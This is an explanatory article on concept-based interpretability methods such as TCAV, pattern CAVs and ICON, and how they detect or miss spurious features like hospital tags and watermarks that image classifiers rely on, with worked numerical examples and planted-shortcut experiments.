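# Concept-based interpretability for finding spurious features that a model relies on

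## Spurious features and why accuracy does not reveal them

Concept-based interpretability is a group of methods for finding concepts inside a trained machine-learning model and testing whether its predictions depend on them. A concept is a property that a person can name or recognise, such as "striped", "ruler" or "female". These methods can help catch models that give right answers for irrelevant reasons. A well-known example involves photographs of horses.

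Image classifiers are programs that assign a picture to classes such as "boat", "car" or "horse". *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two of them on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs made for such comparisons. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that condenses the local details of a picture into one long list of statistics. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. The researchers then computed which pixels had contributed to each decision. The pixels that contributed to the network's decisions lay on the horse, while nearly all of those that contributed to the Fisher vector classifier's decisions lay on a small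 copyright tag in the bottom-left corner.

The photographs came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a watermark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) reports that neither the organisers of the PASCAL competition nor its entrants noticed the watermarks for many years. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they cut the watermark out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell significantly, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The watermark cannot account for all of the 80.45%, since only about one in five horse pictures had it. The classifier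 also responded to riders and wooden hurdles.

Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited him in the early 1900s. A commission of thirteen looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans also failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. He was watching for a slight change of posture that questioners made unknowingly as the taps reached the right number. Pfungst discovered this by changing the cue while keeping the sum the same, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used the same method with the tag.

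### What makes a feature spurious

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious signal as an input feature that predicts the output but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data. In the paper's example, a model estimates a patient's age from an X-ray of the hand. A hospital tag on the X-ray may predict the age group very well in a particular collection of images, but it has no clinical bearing on age. A spurious feature becomes a shortcut once a model learns to use it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

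Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task and cannot be determined from the correlation alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, both in the dataset and in the world. The background is spurious if the task is to recognise birds by their bodies, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the background is relevant and the body is spurious. The pictures and correlations are the same in both cases. Even a feature that predicts the label perfectly can be spurious.

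Statisticians have a stricter definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but this fits machine learning poorly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and night-time brightness. The moon's phase drives both and neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well. Bell and Wang also sorted 287 machine-learning papers by the objection they raised to spurious correlations. Only 12 relied on a causal definition. The objection was that the correlation fails on new data in 126 papers, that it is irrelevant to the task in 104, that it does harm in 80, and that a human would not use it in 53 (a paper could count more than once). One objection can apply to a correlation when another does not. For example, a tag that every hospital in a country put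 on its pneumonia patients would generalise well across that country but be irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues' definition belongs with the complaint about relevance, and they accept that it requires a domain expert to decide whether a feature is spurious. An interpretability method can at best show that a model depends on the tag, and a radiologist has to judge whether that dependence is a fault.

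### Why a test score hides it

Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. The ward that treats most of the pneumonia cases uses a scanner that prints a tag on the image. Tag and diagnosis then agree in 95% of cases:

| | Tag | No tag |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 475 | 25 |
| No pneumonia | 25 | 475 |

A model that ignores the lungs and predicts pneumonia whenever it detects a tag is right about 950 of these patients. It scores 95% again on a fresh test set drawn in the same way. Yet its accuracy is 0% on untagged patients with pneumonia and on tagged patients without it. Suppose a second model uses the lungs and is right 90% of the time in all four groups. Anyone who chooses by test accuracy will pick the first model. At another hospital, where tags are placed on patients at random, the first model's accuracy drops to 50%, while the second's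 stays at 90%.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) measures this with worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature. It is 0% for the tag reader and 90% for the lung reader. The researchers built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the birds in the training data had a matching background. A standard network trained on it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% of a model that uses only the background.

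The fully trained network had classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so even checking its training accuracy group by group would not have revealed the problem. The survey's proposed explanation for such cases is that large models can memorise the few exceptions and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

Held-out data do not reliably guard against such failures, because validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training set, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regression model, that learning a spurious correlation can even improve performance on data drawn the same way as the training data. A developer who tunes a model for accuracy may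 therefore be tuning it to use the tag.

Worst-group accuracy is a better measure, but it requires someone to record whether the tag appears in each test image, so they must already suspect the tag. The groups that matter are also small. In a group of 25 patients, one patient changes the accuracy by four percentage points. Low accuracy in a group also does not prove that the model relies on the tag, because the group may contain harder cases.

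The same arithmetic applies to very different spurious features. Some are acquisition artefacts, which are traces of how the data was recorded. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia model that learned to detect the metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital. Other spurious features belong to the background or context. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water below them, and Samek and Müller mention a network that associated dumbbells with the arm lifting them.

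Personal attributes such as sex can also be spurious features. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, blond men make up only 1,387 of 162,770 training images, so a classifier can use sex to help predict hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average accuracy for such a classifier, but 41.1% in its worst group. In a standard dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "never" and "nobody" are similarly associated with the label "contradiction" because of habits among the crowd workers who wrote the sentences. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* describes a model that is given only the second sentence of each pair and still does significantly better than always guessing the most common label.

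### What a heatmap leaves open

Bach and colleagues found the copyright tag with a heatmap. Their technique passes the model's output score for "horse" backwards through the computation, dividing it at each step until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the original score, and pixels with large shares appear bright. The heatmap shows where in the picture the evidence for the decision lay. That was nearly enough to identify the tag, since the corner of the picture contained little else.

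Spurious features are seldom so conveniently placed. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows heatmaps for three faces given to a model that predicts age. All three heatmaps are bright around the eyes. The researchers traced the score through individual units inside the network and found that the model relied on large irises and round eyes to predict "3–7", more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows for "25–32", and wrinkles, tear sacs and a large nose for "60+". A heatmap for a model that judged age by eye make-up would probably be bright in the same region. Similarly, the heatmap for a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, highlighted its black eye and red stripe but did not show whether the model had used their colour or their shape.

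So knowing which part of an image a model relies on is not enough to identify the feature it uses. Even the location is not useful for some features, such as a difference in contrast between two scanners, which affects the whole X-ray.

### Encoded and used

Concept-based methods use the model's intermediate results, rather than the pixels, to identify what the model relies on. A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, and the last layer produces a score for each class. The list that a layer produces for one input is called its activation. An activation often has hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea.

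Suppose a picture's activation is (2, 0, 1). A direction specifies the fixed proportions in which the numbers change together. Moving along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), for example, adds 0.8 to the third number for every 0.6 added to the first and leaves the second unchanged. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2, which is how far the picture lies along the direction. If pictures with stripes lie far along it and pictures without stripes do not, the direction can stand for "striped".

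The gradient records how fast the class score would rise if each number in the activation grew slightly. Suppose it is (1, −2, 0.5) for the class "zebra". Multiplying it with the direction in the same way gives 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = 1. A small step towards "striped" therefore raises the zebra score, by about as much as the length of the step. (The TCAV score, a common measure of reliance on a concept, is the share of a class's pictures for which this result is positive.)

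These two calculations measure different things. A model encodes a concept if one can read the concept from its activations, and it uses the concept if changing the concept changes the prediction.

The usual way to test whether a model encodes something is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a translation model's first layer carries information about the language of the input. One trains a probe to tell English from French using only that layer's activations. If the information is missing, the probe's error stays high. A linear probe, the simplest kind, also gives a direction in activation space.

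A probe can recover information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that language models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. In controlled tests, probes recovered such properties well above chance even when the researchers had distributed them through the data as random noise. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that the unused information can even be the right answer. In most layers of several language models, probes could read how many times a letter occurs in a word with over 80% accuracy, whether or not the model went on to give the correct count.

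The distinction between information a model encodes and information it uses matters most for personal attributes. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models trained to detect disease carry significant information about age, race and sex in their second-to-last layer. This does not show that the diagnoses depend on that information, and Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, called it unclear how one could establish that they do.

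Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied six image models using 230,697 chest X-rays. They subtracted the part of each activation that a linear formula could predict from a patient attribute, trained a new classifier for the X-ray findings on what remained, and measured how much its AUROC fell. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Probes predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.942, and removing sex lowered the findings classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. Probes predicted heart failure less well, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop for any of the 24 attributes.

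That is good evidence that what a model encodes is a poor guide to what it uses, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use sex at all. The removal was only linear, and a small nonlinear network could still read sex from the cleaned activations at 0.97. Kim and colleagues also tried a nonlinear removal on five attributes, and the order of the attributes did not change. Because the experiment retrains the classifier, the new one can use whatever correlates with the missing attribute. The experiment therefore measures how much a classifier needs the attribute, which may be less than how much an existing classifier relies on it. Heart failure is also not clearly spurious here, since it causes some of the findings, such as fluid in the lungs.

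All of these studies began with a list of attributes. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who has no such list. She receives a model that detects knee arthritis from X-rays, and she does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. She can test any concept for which she can collect examples, but testing "female" or "elderly" will not reveal the tag. She can instead search the model for whatever it responds to and then work out what that is. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL classes by hand and missed a second shortcut, this time in the neural network. They found it only after they used a program to group similar heatmaps. The network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that software had added at the edges of the pictures.

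## How reliance on a named concept is calculated

An auditor who already suspects a hospital tag can test for it directly, most simply by using the accuracy of a linear probe at one of the model's layers as a measure of how much the tag matters. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) lists linear probes among the usual tools for screening medical models. But the probe's accuracy doesn't reflect what the model does after that layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test that takes this into account, called TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), and much of the later work on concepts builds on it.

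### From example pictures to a TCAV score

In TCAV, a set of examples defines the concept. To test whether a network recognises zebras by their stripes, the auditor collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. The pictures need not come from the network's training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept, which they found with an image search engine. The auditor chooses a layer, runs both sets through the network and records that layer's activation f(x) for each picture x.

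She then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and labels the activation "striped" if the total is above zero. The activations whose total is exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The weights form a vector that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. Scaled to length 1, this vector is the concept activation vector (CAV), written v. The classifier seldom separates the two sets perfectly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual accuracy as 80–95%.

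The next step uses the rest of the network. Let h be the part after the chosen layer, which turns an activation into the zebra score (before any conversion to a probability). The sensitivity of picture x to the concept is the rate at which this score changes as the activation moves along the CAV:

S(x) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = (gradient of h at f(x)) · v

The dot stands for the same calculation as in the "striped" and "zebra" example in the previous section. The result is a directional derivative.

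The TCAV score summarises a whole class:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

A score near 1 means that the concept pushes nearly all zebra pictures towards "zebra", and a score near 0 means that it pushes them away. A score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. The score uses only the sign of each derivative because, according to *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021), nobody knows in advance what size of derivative to expect. A tiny effect on every picture therefore gives the same score as a huge one.

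The score is also specific to one layer. Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for the same concept in different layers have different effects on the rest of the network, and they recommend testing several layers.

Some concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, give CAVs that point in similar directions. For these, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on one concept against another, rather than against random pictures. A relative CAV might point from dotted and meshed textures towards striped ones, and the relative TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures whose zebra score rises in that direction. Relative CAVs allow finer distinctions, but a high relative TCAV score is ambiguous, because stripes may raise the zebra score or dots and meshes may lower it.

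### A tag that the model never uses

An example shows how TCAV can give a wrong result. Suppose a layer produces the activation (s, t) for each X-ray, where s measures a real sign of disease in the lungs and t registers a hospital tag. The model's disease score is 2s, which does not depend on t, so a correct test should find no reliance on the tag.

Half the patients in the auditing dataset are sick. Sickness raises s by 1 on average, and the tag raises t by 1. The tag appears on 80% of the X-rays from sick patients and 20% of those from healthy ones. Since four out of five tagged X-rays come from sick patients, tagged X-rays have an average s of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for untagged ones. The average (s, t) is therefore higher by (0.6, 1) for tagged X-rays than for untagged ones. Suppose s and t vary independently within the tagged group and within the untagged group, each with a standard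 deviation of 1.

Here the classifier that best separates the groups uses the direction of the difference. The difference has length √(0.6² + 1²) ≈ 1.17, and dividing by that gives a CAV of about (0.51, 0.86). The gradient of 2s is (2, 0) for every X-ray, so the derivative is always 2 × 0.51 + 0 × 0.86, or about 1.03. Because the derivative is positive for every X-ray, the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible value.

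The error is in the CAV's direction, not in the gradient. A step along this CAV adds some of the tag but also some of the real sign of disease, and the model responds to the sign of disease. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled when it encodes another concept besides the one it is named for. The score for the named concept then includes the effect of the other.

A linear probe doesn't prove reliance either, even if it can read the tag from the model's final output. The probe can tell tagged from untagged X-rays about 72% of the time from (s, t), where guessing would give 50%. It is still right about 62% of the time using only the disease score, because patients with high scores are more likely to be sick, and sick patients usually have tags.

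Suppose the auditor balances her dataset, so that half of the sick and half of the healthy patients have the tag. Tagged and untagged X-rays then have the same average s, and their averages differ by (0, 1). The CAV is (0, 1) and the derivative is 0, even though the model has not changed.

If she cannot balance the dataset, she can take all the examples for the CAV from a single class, as Delzer and Bender advise. Among sick patients alone, tagged and untagged X-rays in this example have the same average s, so the CAV is again (0, 1). This works only if the tag is unrelated to s within the class, so it would fail if the hospital used the tagging scanner for its most severely ill patients.

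The problem also arises with pictures. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes a dataset called BARS, in which nearly all the vertical lines are red and the horizontal ones green. When a model is trained to tell vertical from horizontal lines on this dataset, colour gets a high TCAV score even if the model has learned only orientation. The remedy the survey reports is to generate a second version of each picture with only the concept changed, and compare the model's outputs for the two versions.

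### What the significance test rejects

Kim and colleagues knew that some CAVs are meaningless. Any set of pictures gives a CAV, including one chosen at random, and that CAV will have a TCAV score. They therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with the same concept examples and a new batch of random pictures. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √500)

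They discard the concept unless t is far enough from zero. In one layer of an image classifier, for instance, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test removed it. (Schrouff and colleagues noticed that the published software does something slightly different, and compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures.)

With so many runs, the test detects very small deviations from 0.5. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 gives a t-statistic of about 4.5, which easily passes. Passing is evidence that the average score differs from 0.5, but the effect may still be negligible.

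The test does not correct for the unbalanced dataset, because it rejects directions that change from one run to the next, and a confounded direction changes little. Suppose the auditor keeps her tagged X-rays and draws 100 new untagged ones for each run. The difference in s then moves by only about 0.1 from run to run, around an average of 0.6, so it stays positive. All 500 scores are 1, and the tag passes the test. Comparing these scores with those of random CAVs does not reveal the problem, because random CAVs score 0 about as often as 1.

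More data make the CAV even more stable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied classifiers trained by logistic regression. They assumed that v_N, the CAV from N random examples, approaches a fixed limit v_∞ as N grows. They proved that, under some further mild conditions, √N (v_N − v_∞) approaches a normal distribution, so the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N. Two runs of TCAV on the same model can give scores as different as 0.7 and 0.5, so it also helps to average the score over several runs, which reduces its variance in proportion to the number of runs. But the limit depends on the auditing dataset. In the unbalanced example, the limit is (0.51, 0.86), which is the wrong direction, and collecting more X-rays of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

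Even with a balanced dataset, the TCAV score can be unreliable. The exact CAV of (0, 1) gives a derivative of 0, but a CAV estimated from a limited sample always tilts slightly to one side. The model's gradient is the same everywhere, so this tilt makes the derivative slightly positive for all X-rays or slightly negative for all of them, which gives a score of 1 or 0. Wenkmann and Garreau show that when the true sensitivity is zero, the TCAV score can keep varying however large N is, even as the CAV converges.

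The tilts may go mostly in one direction, because every run uses the same concept examples. If they went equally often in both directions, the scores would average 0.5 and the test would rightly reject the concept. With 30 tagged X-rays, for example, the average s will typically be off by about 0.18 by chance. If each run uses 1,000 new untagged X-rays, their average varies by only about 0.03 between runs. The chance error in the tagged X-rays then determines the direction of the tilt in nearly every run, so the tag passes the test even though the auditor sampled without bias.

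Something similar may explain a result from Schrouff and colleagues. They trained a small network on a version of BARS in which colour was independent of orientation. The network distinguished vertical from horizontal bars with 100% accuracy on the test set, but TCAV still found a significant influence of colour in two of the network's three layers. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, so the network may instead have been very slightly sensitive to colour. TCAV can't distinguish the two explanations because it counts the signs of the derivatives and ignores their sizes.

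Schrouff and colleagues proposed to keep the sizes. In one version of their measure, the auditor subtracts some amount λ of the CAV from a picture's activation and records how far the class score falls:

h(f(x)) − h(f(x) − λv)

This also handles a second weakness of derivatives, which is that they describe only an infinitesimal step. A derivative can be positive whether the probability can rise from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92. But the measure still depends on v. For the unbalanced X-rays, it gives the tag a substantial effect of 2 × 0.51 × λ, even though the tag has no effect.

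### A direction that correlated noise does not tilt

Even with unlimited, balanced data, a classifier can give the wrong direction. Suppose that tagged and untagged X-rays differ by (0, 1), but that s and t now have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. This could happen if both depended on the film's overall exposure.

The classifier can use that correlation. If s is high, t is probably somewhat high for the same reason, so subtracting half of s from t removes some of the noise. The variance falls from 1 to 0.75, while the gap between the groups is still 1, so the classifier's accuracy rises from about 69% to 72%. Its weights are in the proportion (−0.5, 1), and the CAV is about (−0.45, 0.89). The derivative of the disease score is twice the CAV's first component, or about −0.89, for every X-ray. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which would mean that the tag pushes the model strongly away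 from "sick", even though the model still ignores the tag.

The classifier has done its job, which was to tell tagged from untagged X-rays. TCAV needs something else, namely the way in which activations change when the tag is there. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, therefore turn the regression around. Instead of predicting the concept label from the activation, they predict each number in the activation from the concept label. The resulting direction is the pattern CAV, which Rane and colleagues call the signal CAV:

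pattern CAV = (covariance of activation and concept label) / (variance of concept label)

For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern CAV is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it. Noise that is unrelated to the label cancels out in the averages, even if it is correlated between s and t. In the example, the pattern CAV is (0, 1) and the derivative is 0.

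Pahde and colleagues built a similar two-dimensional case, with a model that was insensitive to the concept, and rotated the direction of the noise. The sensitivity measured with a classifier's CAV changed with the angle of the noise, while the sensitivity measured with the pattern CAV stayed at zero. They also proved that the classifier's direction depends on scale. If the numbers that register the tag were ten times larger, an unpenalised logistic regression would give them a tenth of the weight, so the CAV would point less in their direction. The pattern CAV would give them more weight instead.

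Pahde and colleagues estimated the true direction in trained networks by comparing the activations for the same image with and without the concept. Pattern CAVs were closer to it than classifier CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers of an image network, on each of three datasets. One dataset contained synthetic birds whose species differed in a single body part, so a network had to use that part. For two of three networks, pattern CAVs correctly gave TCAV scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier CAVs understated the reliance. For the third network, every method did equally well. Classifier CAVs were better at detecting whether an image contained the concept, and Pahde and colleagues recommend them for that purpose.

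However, the pattern CAV does not correct for confounding. In the first example, the averages differ by (0.6, 1), so their difference points in the same wrong direction as the classifier. The following table gives both directions for the three auditing datasets. The correct derivative is 0 in every row.

| Auditing dataset | Classifier CAV | Derivative | Pattern CAV | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
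| Tag more common among the sick, independent noise | (0.51, 0.86) | 1.03 | (0.51, 0.86) | 1.03 |
| Tag equally common in both, independent noise | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Tag equally common in both, correlated noise | (−0.45, 0.89) | −0.89 | (0, 1) | 0 |

Delzer and Bender therefore apply their one-class rule to pattern CAVs too. They point out that without it, the direction mixes the spurious feature with the features that properly define the class.

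### Dividing a layer among all the concepts at once

Probes and both kinds of CAV measure one concept at a time. In the unbalanced dataset, an auditor who measures only the tag cannot tell that sickness accounts for the difference in s. Rane and colleagues attribute most false alarms to this limitation. In August 2026 they published ICON ("independent canonical concepts"), a method that analyses all the labelled concepts together, along with the outcome, which is the true label the model is supposed to predict. ICON divides the variance of a layer, meaning how much its activations differ from one image to another, and gives each concept a share.

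The calculation starts with two tables that have one row per image. Table H contains the activations, with a column for each number the layer produces. Table C contains the labels, with a column for each concept and one for the outcome. The auditor rescales every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

A layer may have thousands of columns, many of them correlated, while the auditor may have labels for only a few hundred images. Ordinary regression is unreliable under such conditions. ICON therefore begins with partial least squares, a technique that looks for one weighted combination of the columns of H and one of the columns of C that vary together as much as possible:

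choose u and v, each of length 1, to maximise Cov(Hu, Cv)

Here v is a list of weights on the concepts and no longer a CAV. The first combination of concepts might be mostly "tag" with a little "outcome". The method then removes everything that Hu accounts for from H and everything that Cv accounts for from C, and searches the remainders for the next pair. The resulting combinations of activations are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances can be added without double counting. The search stops when a new pair contributes less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the two tables.

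The second stage divides each combination of activations among the original concepts. Write hᵢ for the i-th combination. The method ranks the concepts by the square of their weight in the matching combination of concepts. It then adds them to a regression that predicts hᵢ, one after another, starting with the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the concepts before it left unexplained. If Δᵢₖ is the credit of concept k, its share of the layer is

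share of concept k = sum over i of (gᵢ² × Δᵢₖ) / Var(H)

The factor gᵢ² converts variance in hᵢ into variance of the layer. It is the sum of the squared changes in the columns of H when hᵢ rises by one unit. Var(H) is the total variance of all the columns. The unexplained share is the fraction of Var(H) that the concepts and the outcome do not account for, so all the shares add up to 1. The shares can therefore be compared between layers of different sizes, and between categorical concepts, such as sex, and those measured on a scale, such as age.

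In the unbalanced X-ray example, the final output is a single number, 2s, so there is only one combination of activations. Its correlation is 0.48 with the outcome and 0.29 with the tag. The outcome therefore comes first, with a share of 0.48², or 23%. The tag comes second and has a share of 0, because s is unrelated to the tag among patients with the same diagnosis. The remaining 77% is unexplained. ICON's result for the tag is correct, whereas the tag's TCAV score on the same data was 1. Rane and colleagues also report fewer false alarms with ICON than with probes and CAVs in their tests with planted artefacts.

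In an earlier layer, a concept's share shows that the layer encodes the concept, but not whether the model uses it. For example, ICON would give the tag a share in the layer (s, t), because t encodes the tag and ICON does not use the model's gradient. To judge whether the model uses a concept, Rane and colleagues follow the shares from layer to layer and look for concepts that persist up to the output.

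All of this assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly. If a model reacts to any unusual exposure, whether the X-ray is too dark or too bright, its output could depend heavily on brightness and yet have no linear correlation with it. The effect of brightness would then be counted in the unexplained share.

The unexplained share also contains the effects of concepts that the auditor did not list, and ICON cannot separate the two. The share can be large without a hidden shortcut. In the example, the 77% is legitimate variation in the lungs of patients with the same diagnosis. Large values seem to be normal in practice. When Rane and colleagues used nine artefacts and nine diagnoses to examine skin-lesion classifiers, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer.

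An incomplete list of concepts also distorts the results, because the calculation can attribute a missing concept's share of the variance to a listed one. If the auditor of the X-ray model left out the outcome, the calculation would attribute 0.29², or about 8%, of the output's variance to the tag. Rane and colleagues advise auditors to include every concept they have labels for.

The order in which concepts are credited with variance is a convention. When the tag and the outcome are correlated, part of the variance could be attributed to either, and the data don't determine which. ICON assigns this shared part to the concept with the larger weight. One alternative, the Shapley value, averages over all possible orders. The table below compares the two for four versions of the X-ray model that use the tag to different degrees. The last column gives the variance due to the tag's own effect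 on the score, which one could measure by adding the tag to an image and removing it.

| Disease score | Tag's share, ICON | Tag's share, average of both orders | Tag's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s | 0% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 2s + t | 2.6% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| 2s + 1.9t | 5.8% | 14.9% | 9.0% |
| 2s + 2.1t | 24.5% | 15.4% | 9.9% |

Averaging raises a false alarm for the model that does not use the tag, and ICON does not. Rane and colleagues chose ICON's rule for this reason, because they intend the method for screening. But ICON understates the model's reliance on the tag as long as the outcome has the larger weight. When the tag's weight becomes larger, between the third and fourth rows, the tag's share more than quadruples although the model has barely changed. A small share for a concept that is closely correlated with the outcome is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the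 concept.

Rane and colleagues describe ICON as observational and recommend following it up with targeted tests. For example, an auditor can assemble a second set of patients in which the suspect concept is not correlated with the outcome and check whether the model makes more errors on that set.

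## Experiments with planted shortcuts

The worked examples above show how a method can fail, but not how often it fails in trained networks. If a TCAV score suggests that a working X-ray model relies on a hospital tag, usually nobody knows whether the score is right. Researchers avoid this problem by training models with known shortcuts. They add an artefact to the training images of one class, train a model, confirm that it uses the artefact, and then check whether an interpretability method detects it. Most also train a model without the artefact to see whether the method raises false alarms.

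### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues ran such an experiment when they introduced TCAV. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. With probability p, the noise level, they replaced the correct word with a random one such as "rabbit", so at p = 0 every picture of a cab carried the word "cab". They trained four networks, each at a different noise level between 0 and 1.

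They tested each network on pictures without captions. A network that had learned to read the captions should do badly on these, and one that recognised the objects should do well. For TCAV, they made image CAVs from the pictures of each class, and caption CAVs from pictures in which they had randomly shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

All four networks recognised cabs mainly by the image, even at p = 0, when the caption alone would have been enough. The TCAV score was also higher for the image than for the caption. For cucumbers, the networks relied sometimes on the caption and sometimes on the image. Their accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the image.

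The networks in the cab result largely ignored an artefact that predicted the label perfectly, which shows why researchers have to confirm that a model uses an artefact. The experiment is encouraging evidence for TCAV, but it covers only four networks, and Kim and colleagues do not quantify how closely the scores and accuracies agree. They also acknowledge that their ground truth is approximate. A network with high accuracy on caption-free pictures can classify them without captions, but it may still use captions when they are present. For example, it might recognise every plain picture of a cab and still answer "cucumber" when the picture carries that word.

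### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested this more directly, by adding the artefact to images and counting how often the model's answer changed. They used hand X-rays, which a model sorts into five age groups, knee X-rays, which it grades for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The artefacts were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In each experiment, one artefact marked one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands.

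They measured each model's reliance with a spurious score. For the tag and the pre-puberty class, it is

spurious score = P(model answers "pre-puberty" with the tag added, given that it answered something else without the tag)

A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". The model is spurious if adding the tag moves more than 170 of them to "pre-puberty", and it can be normal only if the tag moves fewer than 20.

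With both kinds of model in hand, Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures:

- The measure for known signals compares a spurious model's explanation of a tagged image with an ideal explanation, which gives weight to the tag alone.
- The measure for unknown signals compares the explanations of spurious and normal models on untagged images. If they look alike, an engineer who has only untagged images gets no warning.
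- The false-alarm measure compares the explanations of spurious and normal models on tagged images. If they look alike, the method seems to implicate the tag even when the model ignores it.

For TCAV on the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used as concepts the artefacts and six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect to judge age, such as the finger joints. A radiologist marked these parts in the images. They used 325 images per concept and trained each CAV 100 times. They then compared sets of TCAV scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions.

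TCAV revealed the spurious models' reliance on the tag and the stripes when those artefacts were among the concepts tested, but it missed the blur even when the blur was included. When the concepts tested were only the parts of the hand, the scores of spurious and normal models did not differ significantly.

Heatmaps also failed on the blur. Adebayo and colleagues tried four kinds and scored their similarity to the ideal heatmap, where 1 means identical. On hand X-rays, they scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. Heatmaps also raised false alarms. When a normal model received a tagged hand X-ray, its heatmaps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to one that showed only the tag.

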